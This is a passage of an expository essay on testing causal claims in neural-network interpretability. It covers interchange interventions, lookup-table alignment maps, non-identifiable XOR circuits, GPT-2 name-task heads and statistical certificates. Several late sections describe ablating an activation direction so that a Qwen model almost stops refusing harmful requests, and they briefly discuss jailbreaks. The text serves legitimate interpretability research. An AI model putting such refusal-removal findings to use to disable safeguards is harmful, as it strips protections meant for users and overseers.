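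Swapping S from (4,5,6) into the run on (1,3,5) gives the pair (456,135). No input normally produces a pair of different numbers, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it. The pair also determines the algorithm's answer, since 456 gives i+j = 9 and 135 gives k = 5, for a total of 14. By the third condition, some activations make the network output 14, so we choose those.

The rival algorithm computes T = j+k first and then adds i. Taking T = 11 from 456 and i = 1 from 135 gives a total of 12. A second map can translate the same pair, (456,135), into activations that make the network output 12. The network passes the test both for adding i and j first and for adding j and k first, with a different map for each.

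Each map gets all 999,000 pairs of different numbers right because whoever built it worked out the answers in advance. The map does the adding, and the rest of the network only outputs the result.

The full proof extends this to infinite lists of inputs and to several layers. A single real number can label any input on the list. Small enough changes to the activations don't change the answer, so there are always more activations available for each answer, and every mismatched combination can have its own. The spare coordinate carries a record of the input and earlier swaps to the next layer, where the construction repeats.

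### Random networks that pass

Such maps provably exist, but people may not be able to find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity and scored them on held-out pairs of inputs. The simplest maps used whole neurons, the next used rotations or reflections, and the most complex were invertible neural networks.

One task was hierarchical equality, the comparison of two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, scores for the algorithms that compute equality fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original study of this task. With the most complex maps, the scores were close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 percent for the algorithm that compares both pairs. Simpler maps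 caught up gradually as the networks trained.

The other task was indirect object identification, the name task from the work on GPT-2. The algorithm has a single yes-or-no variable for whether the sentence has the form "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". It answers B in the first case and A in the second. The team tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but all four reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent before training, when their weights were random. The two smaller models scored lower after training.

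The team tracked the scores for the largest model through training. The model began to get the task right at around step 3,000. A complex map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

A network that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, probably because the score includes very few cases where the base and source are the same. In those cases, an invertible map returns the original activations and the network gives its usual wrong answer. On other pairs, the map can produce new activations that give the right answer. A researcher can catch this by reporting the network's ordinary accuracy next to its score on swaps. But this check would not catch a network that solves the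 task by some other algorithm, which is the case the theorem covers.

### Whether the maps are hard to learn

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but suggest that the maps it describes are hard to find. They write that the team that proved it had found the search "strikingly difficult", even with invertible networks of many layers. If so, the theorem would matter less in practice, because a researcher would be unlikely to find such a map by accident.

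In these two tasks, the results support this for only one algorithm, the one that stores only the identity of the first object. Its score stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. The maps for the equality relations and for the order of the names could be learned even on random networks, though this took some effort. In one run on the smallest Pythia model, training made no visible progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded. The team found no good alignment for one trained copy of the 410-million-parameter model, although that copy had learned the task. They suspect that they hadn't trained the map well enough.

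For the exception, Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same hidden activations, so the activations still contained the information about the first object. When they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on them, but with the full training set it could not get above 55 percent even on the training examples. The map apparently lacked the capacity to memorize so many cases.

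They also measured how close together different inputs were in the network's third layer. The smallest distance between inputs that agreed on both equality relations was 0.00033, compared with 0.015 between inputs that did not. In the original inputs, the corresponding distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The trained network had therefore pushed inputs together when their differences did not matter for the task. This made the object's identity hard to recover but did not erase it. Such difficulty can reveal something about a network, but researchers can't rely on it to prevent a false match.

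### Counting explanations of a tiny network

The second problem can arise even with simple maps. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions narrow it down to one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough to search the possibilities systematically.

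Their main example is a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The table compares two algorithms for computing XOR.

| A, B | "A or B" | "Not both" | "A without B" | "B without A" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
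| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both to be true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then requires either to be true. The first algorithm's first step gives the same results for (0,1) and (1,0), while the second's gives the same results for (0,0) and (1,1).

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they began with an algorithm, tried every group of neurons as the location of each variable, and tested each placement with interchange interventions. For this example, they tested only the two algorithms in the table, out of 56 possible for a network of this depth. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

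In the second, they began with the network. They went through its circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR correctly after they deleted everything else. For every neuron in each of these circuits, they listed the logic gates consistent with its activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have more than one interpretation. If it adds its inputs, A and B, its value is 0 on (0,0), 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 on (1,1). It computes "A or B" if we count any value above 0.5 as true, and "A and B" if we set the cutoff at 1.5.

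When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true number of interpretations is probably much higher, because the team had to skip the larger circuits.

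Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. The problem might therefore be milder in language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, but we can't assume so. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behavior. Any working circuit for the whole network could continue through any of these, so if the network has any working circuit, it has at least 3,209.

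### What the counts mean

The largest counts are the least relevant to claims about interventions. Méloux and colleagues obtained the 45,543 interpretations by matching logic gates to activations in ordinary runs of each circuit, without swapping anything. Such a match is more like successful decoding than evidence that later neurons use a value as the gate's output. Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, because adding an unnecessary neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit.

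The 159 placements passed interchange interventions, but the test was easy. Apart from random noise, XOR has only four inputs, so each variable has only 16 base-source pairs, and there are only two possible answers. The network that adds digits has a million pairs and 28 possible answers, which makes a coincidental match much less likely.

Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but both explanations can be true. In the network where L₂ copies i+j from L₁, both units carry i+j and pass the test for it. The important result is that one network passed the test for two algorithms whose first steps lose different information. Méloux and colleagues note that full causal abstraction also requires accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. That requirement would presumably rule out some of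 these placements, though the paper doesn't show how many.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

Lookup tables like the ones in the proof are impossible if the alignment map has to be linear. A linear map can rotate or stretch the activations, but it must apply the same rule to all of them, so it can't assign a separate answer to each mismatched pair.

The experiments suggest that this restriction helps. On the name task, rotations aligned well with the fully trained model but not with the random one. Rotations also distinguished between algorithms in another task from Sutter and colleagues, where the network receives three pairs of objects and answers yes if the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair separately from whether either outer pair matches. Another checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle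 and right pairs both match, then whether either is true. Both algorithms give the right answers, but rotations scored higher for the first, and the second's score approached the 50 percent expected by chance in later layers.

However, using only linear maps such as rotations assumes that the network encodes each variable in its own linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues distinguish this hypothesis from two others: that each variable has its own neurons, and that a variable may be encoded in any form. If the linear assumption is wrong, the test will miss variables that the network uses.

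Suppose a single unit holds 10i + j, so it holds 13 when i is 1 and j is 3. If later layers separate the two digits again, the network uses i and j as distinct variables. Replacing only the first digit with a 4 would give 43, and the network would respond as though i had changed. But no rotation can make this swap, because the unit has only one coordinate. Geiger and colleagues describe a somewhat similar real case, in which small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat sequences stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude.

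It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Geiger and colleagues say that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several results as evidence of nonlinear representations, including the ring in which some models arrange the days of the week. The two groups seem to mean different things by "linear". No single direction encodes the day, but the ring lies in a flat subspace, which researchers can isolate with a rotation and swap as a whole.

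A low linear score may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable, as with the first linear probe of Othello-GPT. A high linear score isn't conclusive either, because rotations on the name task sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. The restriction doesn't rule out any of the 159 placements in the XOR network, because those swaps used whole neurons and needed no rotation.

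### A circuit and its rearranged twin

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which even a very simple translation seems to allow too much. The original circuit follows the usual algorithm for hierarchical equality. Its four inputs, a₁ to a₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is whether a₁ equals a₂, B₂ is whether a₃ equals a₄, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

The rearranged circuit computes the left comparison, D₁ = (a₁ = a₂), but nothing uses the result. A second unit, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

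These circuits always give the same answers. Each can also be translated exactly into the other, because the missing right comparison is true whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. The final answer is yes only if both pairs match or neither does.

The table shows what happens on the input (1,1,0,1) when an experimenter tries to set the left comparison to false.

| Intervention | Left comparison | Right comparison | Answer |
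|---|---|---|---|
| Original circuit, none | True | False | No |
| Original circuit, set B₁ to false | False | False | Yes |
| Rearranged circuit, none | D₁ is true | Not computed separately | No |
| Rearranged circuit, set D₁ to false | D₁ is false | Not computed separately | No |
| Rearranged circuit, set D₁ to false and make D₂ compute "a₃ and a₄ differ" | D₁ is false | Now determines D₂ | Yes |

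The ordinary intervention on D₁ has no effect. To reproduce what happens in the original circuit, the experimenter also has to rewrite the rule for D₂. If we count this as the translation of "set the left comparison to false", the rearranged circuit implements the original algorithm. Most people would probably say it doesn't implement that algorithm, because it never compares the right pair separately or uses its comparison of the left pair.

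The adding network from the discussion of probes has the same structure. Its unit A holds i+j and affects nothing, while unit B holds the total and determines the output. We can translate these units into

S = A and w = B − A,

which is a linear, invertible map. On (1,3,5), S is 4 and w is 5. If we take S = 9 from (4,5,6) and translate back, A becomes 9 and B becomes 9+5 = 14, so the output is 14. The same works for every base and source. With this map, a network that adds all three numbers at once passes the swap test for an algorithm that adds i and j first.

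No rotation can produce this result in the current network. But if unit A held 10(i+j), which would not change any output, some rotation of the three units would also pass the test. So if we require a rotation, the verdict depends on the scale of a unit that has no effect on the output.

Testing the connections separately gives a clearer answer. Changing only what A sends to the output leaves the output at 9, because that connection has a weight of zero. But this test treats the network's own units and connections as the real parts. Someone who accepts the translation could reply that S corresponds to a joint change in A and B, so testing A alone is irrelevant.

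Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the rearranged circuit implements the original algorithm in a minimal sense. With the translation, an experimenter knows exactly how to control the circuit and can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. They say that if a child solved the task in the rearranged way, we might not want to explain the child's success as the result of representing whether two faces have the same expression.

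### Success on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation largely by how well it predicts behavior in new cases. The lookup tables in the proof don't help with such predictions. A table built for digits has no entry for (12,3,5), and someone would have to know the right answer already to add one.

The best evidence for this approach comes from an additional experiment by Sutter and colleagues on the name task. Their main experiments tested the maps on new sentences but reused names from training. When the team tested on entirely different names, even a complex map failed on the random network. On the trained network, a complex map still scored 100 percent and a rotation did reasonably well. The main text mentions only that the learned map fails to generalize, but the detailed results show that it failed only on the random network.

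So it matters which inputs are new. Success on held-out sentences was weak evidence, because the random network could do equally well. Held-out names separated the trained network from the random one, presumably because the random network's map depended on having seen the particular names. Researchers should therefore hold out whatever a lookup table would need to contain. This result comes from one task and one size of model, and it doesn't show whether the rotation or the more complex map better describes the trained network.

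The 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which included prices in Turkish lira, fits the same pattern because its successful predictions relied only on linear maps. Geiger and colleagues suggest that such predictions work when the variables are native to how the network operates, because a new kind of input can then produce the right value of the variable without the researcher's help.

New inputs can't settle every case. XOR has no inputs beyond the four in the table, so we can't test an explanation of the tiny network on a fifth. The original circuit and its twin also agree on all 16 possible inputs. To distinguish them, we would have to change the task or train them further. For example, if the right-hand inputs became arrows, the original circuit could reuse its final step once B₂ responded correctly to arrows, but the twin would need a new D₂, which handles everything at once.

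### Preferring simpler maps

We might instead accept complex maps but prefer simple ones. On the name task, the simplest map that worked became simpler as the largest model learned. A rotation of 16 coordinates is also much more compact than the lookup table for the adding network, since 120 numbers determine the rotation and the table needs 999,000 entries.

The difficulty is deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the debate about how powerful a probe should be. In that debate, researchers proposed using control tasks, description length and explicit tradeoffs between accuracy and complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

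Comparing the score with that of an untrained copy of the network is still useful. For the 410-million-parameter model, the difference would be close to zero with the eight-layer map, because both copies score nearly perfectly, but it would be large with a rotation. That large difference shows that the rotation's score depends on something the model learned, though it doesn't prove that the rotation has found the right variable.

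Preferring simpler algorithms or smaller circuits is a less promising way to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

### Accepting several descriptions

Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, they could treat all the explanations that do this equally well as equivalent.

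This is reasonable when the differences don't matter for the claim. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 in a logic circuit changes nothing of interest, and Méloux and colleagues didn't count such variants separately. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether a network carries i+j anywhere doesn't need to choose between L₁ and its copy.

It is harder to accept when the claim is about which steps the network takes. One of the two lookup tables for the adding network lists the activations that will produce 14, the other lists those that will produce 12, and both are correct. They conflict only when someone uses the first as evidence that the network adds i and j before k. If we put both algorithms in one class, we have to give up that claim and say only that the network adds three numbers, which we already knew from its answers.

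## Writing a claim that could fail, and testing it

A network that adds three numbers adds them whatever happens inside it, so no result about its components could refute the bare statement that it adds. To learn something about a component, a researcher needs a claim that rules out some results. One way to write such a claim is:

> Component C performs operation f in behavior B, on inputs D, under interventions I, if these responses and these non-responses occur at a rate of at least r.

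The table fills in this form for a unit L in the network that returns i+j+k.

| Part of the claim | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| C, the component | Unit L, taking its value as it stands | A researcher can translate the activations in a way that fits almost any algorithm |
| f, the operation | Adding i and j | Any change in the output seems to confirm the claim |
| B, the behavior | Returning i+j+k | Readers may assume that L does the same job in other tasks |
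| D, the inputs | Whole numbers from 0 to 20 | The claim seems to cover inputs that nobody tested |
| I, the interventions | Swap L's value between inputs; change i, j or k alone | Another choice of replacement value could reverse the result |
| Responses | A swap from (4,5,6) into (1,3,5) gives 14; L rises by 1 when i does | A large effect counts as success even if it is the wrong effect |
| Non-responses | A swap from (0,4,11) into (1,3,5) still gives 9; L stays the same when k changes | A component that responds to everything, or disrupts everything, can pass |
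| r, the rate | 99 percent for responses and 99 percent for non-responses | The researcher can decide afterwards that 70 percent is good enough |

These tests would not distinguish L from a unit that receives the finished sum from an earlier layer, so the claim that L does the adding also requires a test of the paths into L. Incompatible descriptions can pass the same test, so it helps to name a rival operation and include an input for which the two operations give different results. The swap from (0,4,11) does this, because it would change the answer to 16 if L held j+k.

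A claim needs to specify its interventions in as much detail as its inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier from 512 units to 256, then checked whether the two versions still gave the same answer after matching swaps, in which units take their values from another image. When each remaining unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the two versions agreed 98.4 percent of the time, but when the chance was 50 percent, they agreed only 55.9 percent of the time. A claim that the compressed network matches the original under swaps therefore needs to state that chance, because otherwise it could describe either result.

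### Which sentence the evidence supports

The kind of evidence determines how strong an f a researcher can write. Joshi and colleagues illustrate all three of Pearl's levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations at one layer and y be whether the model refuses.

The question at the level of association is whether h predicts y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). The question at the level of intervention is whether setting h to a chosen value h̃ changes how often the model refuses, meaning that p(y | do(h = h̃)) differs from p(y). After a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals) succeeds, we might ask the counterfactual question of what value of h would have made the model refuse that prompt.

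| Level | Sentence the evidence supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and the result will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

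Counterfactuals about a single run are easier to check in a network than in a patient, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and change only h. But the result on one prompt is weak evidence about what would happen on another.

None of the supported sentences specifies an operation. Suppose an intervention at this layer makes a model refuse a request. The layer might carry a judgment that the request is harmful, or only the decision to refuse. An experimenter could distinguish the two by repeating the intervention while asking the model, "Is this request harmful?" The answer should change to yes if the layer carries the judgment, and stay the same if it carries only the decision. Moving up Pearl's levels is therefore not enough unless the claim also specifies f.

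Some experiments are also hard to assign to a level. Joshi and colleagues class interchange interventions as interventional in the instructions for their survey of published claims, but as counterfactual in their checklist for authors. Elsewhere they explain that counterfactual reasoning motivates the swaps, although the test measures a pattern across many pairs of inputs.

The survey compared the wording of 185 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. It placed words such as "performs", "computes" and "encodes" at the top level. It found that 53.5 percent of the claims were stronger than their methods could support, usually by one level. Language models did most of the annotation, with some human checks. When seven models classified the claims separately, the share classified as too strong ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Treating some common phrases, such as "the circuit", as naming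 conventions lowered the 53.5 percent figure to 47 percent. The survey measures how readers could understand the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the papers' findings are unreliable.

### Stating the assumptions

Even a precise claim rests on assumptions. Lin and Liu call these "identification assumptions", the conditions under which a causal conclusion follows from the results. They list three for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small: the circuit contains every pathway behind the behavior, patching does not activate other pathways, and the difference between the two names' logits captures what matters about the behavior.

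They want authors who make causal claims to list such assumptions in a numbered section. For each assumption, the authors would provide a test, analyze how the conclusions would change if it were false, or describe a finding that would count against it.

In an audit of 10 papers, Lin and Liu found no section of this kind. Six of the papers partly discussed assumptions, and three partly checked how sensitive their conclusions were. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found none. But both samples are small and hand-picked, and only one person coded the first. The two coders in the second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

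A paper without a section on identification assumptions may still test them. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported groups of heads for which it failed the test, though they didn't call completeness an identification assumption. A list of assumptions would probably have been more useful for the second assumption, because Makelov and colleagues showed only later that patching a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway.

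### A claim about three heads in GPT-2

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, report a result for GPT-2 small that shows how to fill in the form. They used the familiar name task, with 12 templates and 149 names. They paired each base prompt with a source prompt that differed only in which name was repeated. If the base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the source has "Mary gave" instead, so the right answer changes from Mary to John. They ran the model on the base prompt, replaced the outputs of selected heads at the last token with those from the source prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the source's answer.

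Swapping heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from 0) succeeded for 90.5 percent of 2,048 pairs. Among the 14 most influential heads, swapping the best single head succeeded 7.2 percent of the time, and swapping the best combination of two succeeded 46.6 percent of the time. All three heads are among the ones Wang and colleagues had named S-Inhibition Heads.

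He and colleagues describe sets like this as carrying the answer. A fuller version of the claim would be:

> In GPT-2 small, the outputs of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the last token carry the answer when the model chooses between two names. On prompts from these templates, replacing those outputs with outputs from a prompt that has the other answer makes the model prefer that answer at least 90 percent of the time. Replacing them with outputs from a prompt that has the same answer leaves the preference unchanged at least 90 percent of the time.

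The last sentence adds to the original test, in which the source always had a different answer. The heads might instead carry the identity of the repeated name, or only its position (first or second name in the sentence). Later heads could use either to avoid the wrong name. The table shows the result expected under each possibility when the base is the prompt above.

| Source prompt | If the heads carry the answer | If they carry the repeated name | If they carry its position |
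|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John…, Mary gave… | John | John | John |
| John and Mary…, John gave… | Mary | Mary | John |
| Anna and Tom…, Anna gave… | Tom | No clear prediction | John |
| Mary and John…, John gave…, with a different place and object | Mary | Mary | Mary |

The published swaps are all like the first row, where the three hypotheses agree. The second row uses the same two names in the opposite order. If the model usually answered John after this swap, the claim that the heads carry the answer would be wrong, even though the 90.5 percent figure would still be correct. For the third row, the experimenter needs to score all four names, because comparing only Tom and Mary could miss a switch to John.

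The result needs at least three controls:

1. Random components. In a small Qwen model, He and colleagues found that random sets of two to nine heads succeeded about 1 percent of the time. But the three heads in GPT-2 were the best of many possible sets, so a fair comparison would give the control the same search and report its best set too.
2. An untrained network. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights would prefer the wrong name about half the time, so a swap that did nothing would seem to succeed about half the time. To avoid this, the experimenter should count only pairs on which the network answers both prompts correctly before the swap.
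3. Held-out inputs. The 2,048 pairs were separate from those used to choose the 14 candidate heads, but they came from the same kind of templates. A harder test would use new names in new sentence structures.

A success rate below 90 percent on new pairs from the original templates would refute the claim as written. If an untrained network did equally well after the same search, the score would not be evidence of anything GPT-2 had learned. A failure on new sentence structures would refute the broader claim that GPT-2 generally uses these heads to choose between two names, but not the narrow claim about the original templates. An earlier component might have computed which name was repeated, so even passing every test would support only the claim that the heads carry this information, not that they compute it.

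### How many interventions are enough

The success rate of 90.5 percent is so close to the threshold of 90 percent that an estimate from a sample of prompts could easily fall on the wrong side. He and colleagues measured this risk by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's rate, so that the claim was false. When they estimated every candidate's rate from the same 100 prompts, at least one seemed to pass 38 percent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16 percent of the time.

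Their alternative is a "certificate", a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence to assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it is at most α, however long the experiment runs.

A simplified version for one set of heads works like a bet. Suppose the claim is that the success rate is above 90 percent, and the researcher bets that it is 95. The score starts at 1. After each success, the researcher multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and after each failure by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true rate is exactly 90 percent, the average multiplier is

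0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. A researcher who asserts the claim when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of error if the claim is false. This takes at least 56 successes, or more if there are any failures. The full method combines many such bets, because nobody knows the true rate beforehand.

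The evidence grows slowly if the real network behaves almost like one for which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this with an information distance:

D* = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_a(θ) ‖ P_a(θ′)).

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would falsify the claim, and w_a is the share of trials spent on experiment a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′. The formula finds the nearest falsifying mechanism and the mix of experiments that best distinguishes it from the real one. Any certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

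log(1/α) / D*

trials, using the natural logarithm. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough. This is the situation of someone who tries to discover the order in which a network adds three numbers by checking only its answers.

For one set of heads with success rate μ and threshold τ, the distance is

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1−μ) log((1−μ)/(1−τ)).

The next table applies this to GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, which were trained with one recipe but different random seeds. The minimum numbers of interventions are approximate because they come from rounded success rates. The medians are from simulated audits with α = 0.05.

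| Model | Task accuracy | Heads needed for over 90% | Success rate of that set | Minimum interventions | Median interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 3 | 90.5% | 21,000 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 2 | 96.3% | 110 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 2 | 90.7% | 11,000 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 2 | 97.5% | 70 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 2 | 90.5% | 21,000 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 2 | 95.6% | 140 | 656 |

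Halving a small gap between the success rate and the threshold r makes the test require about four times as many interventions. For GPT-2 small, lowering r from 90 to 85 percent would reduce the minimum from about 21,000 interventions to about 220. Researchers therefore have good reason to consider how many interventions they can run when choosing r, as long as they choose it before the main experiment.

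### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

All six models do the task almost perfectly, but GPT-2 small needs three heads and the others need two. He et al. found the same kind of difference in 30 small recurrent networks that had learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100 percent accurate, but at a threshold of 90 percent, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in 1 network.

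These differences depend partly on the threshold. At 95 percent, seeds 49 and 343 need three heads instead of two, and GPT-2 small needs four from the pool of 14. In one model, the number of heads needed at this threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed high. A different number of heads doesn't imply a different algorithm, since a network may divide the same step among more heads.

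He and his colleagues then tested newer models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the name task, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each main experiment, they recorded the claim, the candidate heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. For 89 percent of these, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted with 80 percent confidence. The three failures were all at a threshold of 98 percent in the smallest model, where the success rates were only about 98.0 to 98.1 percent.

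The 5 percent limit on error applies to each claim separately, so a few false certificates among 220 would not have been surprising. All the certified sets exceeded their thresholds on a fresh sample, although that sample came from the same prompt generator.

One example is enough to show that a small set of heads is sufficient, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every alternative. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. For capital cities, the smallest sufficient set has exactly two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models are at least 99.9 percent accurate.

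### What the certificates establish

The same study certified claims about refusal. Removing one direction from the activations of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 91 percent to 0.2 percent. Adding a similar direction made it refuse 98 percent of harmless requests. These results support the claim that the directions affect the output, but not that either one carries a judgment of harm. The scoring only checked the first 12 tokens of each response for phrases such as "I cannot", so it does not show whether the model's answers were useful.

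A certificate can even confirm a claim that gives no information about the component. For the smallest model, He and colleagues certified that it refuses fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests when a certain direction is removed. But this model normally refuses 6 percent of them, so the claim would be true without removing anything. They acknowledge that ablation reveals little about this model. A claim that the direction affects refusal would have to include the normal rate.

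The name-task certificates support a stronger claim, because the swap has to produce a particular preference. They show that the heads carry something that determines the choice between the two names, but not what it is. The experiments on recurrent networks come closer to a complete test of carrying, because in half of the swaps the base and source had the same parity, so the answer should have stayed the same. None of the certificates supports the claim that a component "computes" something, because the experiments did not test how the components' values arise from their inputs.

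### Checking the results during an experiment

Researchers often look at their results as they come in and stop when the score seems high enough. An ordinary confidence interval isn't designed for this, because it assumes they chose the number of trials in advance. If they look often enough, the score is likely to seem convincing at some point by chance.

Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences, which give an interval after every trial. With probability 1−δ, all the intervals contain the true average, so researchers can check as often as they like. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version after n trials is the average so far plus or minus

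b_n = √(log(2/δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²).

The values of δ_n add up to δ, so the method spreads the allowed chance of error over all possible stopping points. After 2,000 trials with δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.0 percentage points. A comparable interval for a fixed number of trials would have a margin of 3.0 points. The method's margin is wider because it has to hold whenever the tester stops. A version based on betting, which gives a narrower margin when scores vary little, had a margin of about 0.5 points in one of Asiaee's experiments.

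That experiment also used GPT-2 small and the name task. It measured how much of the normal difference between the names' logits came back when the experimenter restored selected heads in a run on a corrupted prompt:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (normal score − corrupted score).

A circuit of 13 heads had an average recovery of 0.972. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify that the average was at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875. Recoveries below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 as 1, so the average can't show how often patching made the model worse or pushed the score above its normal value.

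Asiaee also certified recovery of at least 0.90 for a three-head circuit, but its heads were Name Movers, not the ones He and colleagues found. Both results can be true because one study measured how much of the logit difference was recovered, while the other measured how often the preferred name changed. The claim "three heads are enough for the name task" is ambiguous unless it states the intervention and the score.

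Researchers may also want to focus on inputs or interventions that seem likely to fail. This would normally bias the average, but Asiaee corrects for it by giving less weight to interventions that the experimenter chose more often than originally planned. But for one compressed network that matched the original very well, certification took 131 trials with this kind of sampling and 64 without it.

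A researcher who tests many components and reports the best one also needs a stricter error limit for each. Dividing a total error limit of 5 percent equally among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small leaves about 0.035 percent per head. These methods make a reported rate more trustworthy, but as Asiaee points out, they don't show whether the chosen description captures the network's causal structure.

### Whether usefulness is the better test

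All this may seem unnecessary if a method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Nanda and colleagues that researchers should choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to a real goal, and judge their methods by how models behave on those tasks. On this view, a probe that reliably flags dangerous requests is a success even if no one can explain it.

The argument has some support. Measures of internal quality can mislead, as the good labels for random networks showed, and some practical results are impressive. For example, Joshi and colleagues mention work in which concepts extracted from a network helped chess grandmasters improve.

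They reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that failed when the data changed, and model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. Knowing which assumptions a method depends on could help predict such failures before anyone relies on the method.

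This is a good argument for testing whether a result transfers, but it doesn't prove that every useful method needs a correct account of the mechanism. If engineers can sample the inputs they care about, they can measure a probe's performance on them directly. A claim about mechanism can also fail to transfer. The result for the three heads in GPT-2 comes from only 12 templates, so it may not hold for other prompts.

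Explaining a mechanism is most useful when the important cases can't be tested yet, as with future jailbreaks. If experiments had shown that a component represents whether a request is harmful, rather than just responding to certain words, we would have some reason to expect it to work on a harmful request with unfamiliar wording. A high success rate on existing jailbreaks would be weaker evidence, because a component that only responds to certain words could achieve it too.

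To the related objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, Lin and Liu answer that their rule applies only to authors who use causal language, and that others can describe their results without it. Researchers who don't need to know the mechanism can also leave out f. For the Qwen model, they could write: "With this direction removed, the model refuses fewer than 10 percent of these 572 harmful requests, compared with 91 percent normally." This claim could still fail, and it is specific enough for someone who wants to know how easily a person with access to the model's activations could disable its refusals.
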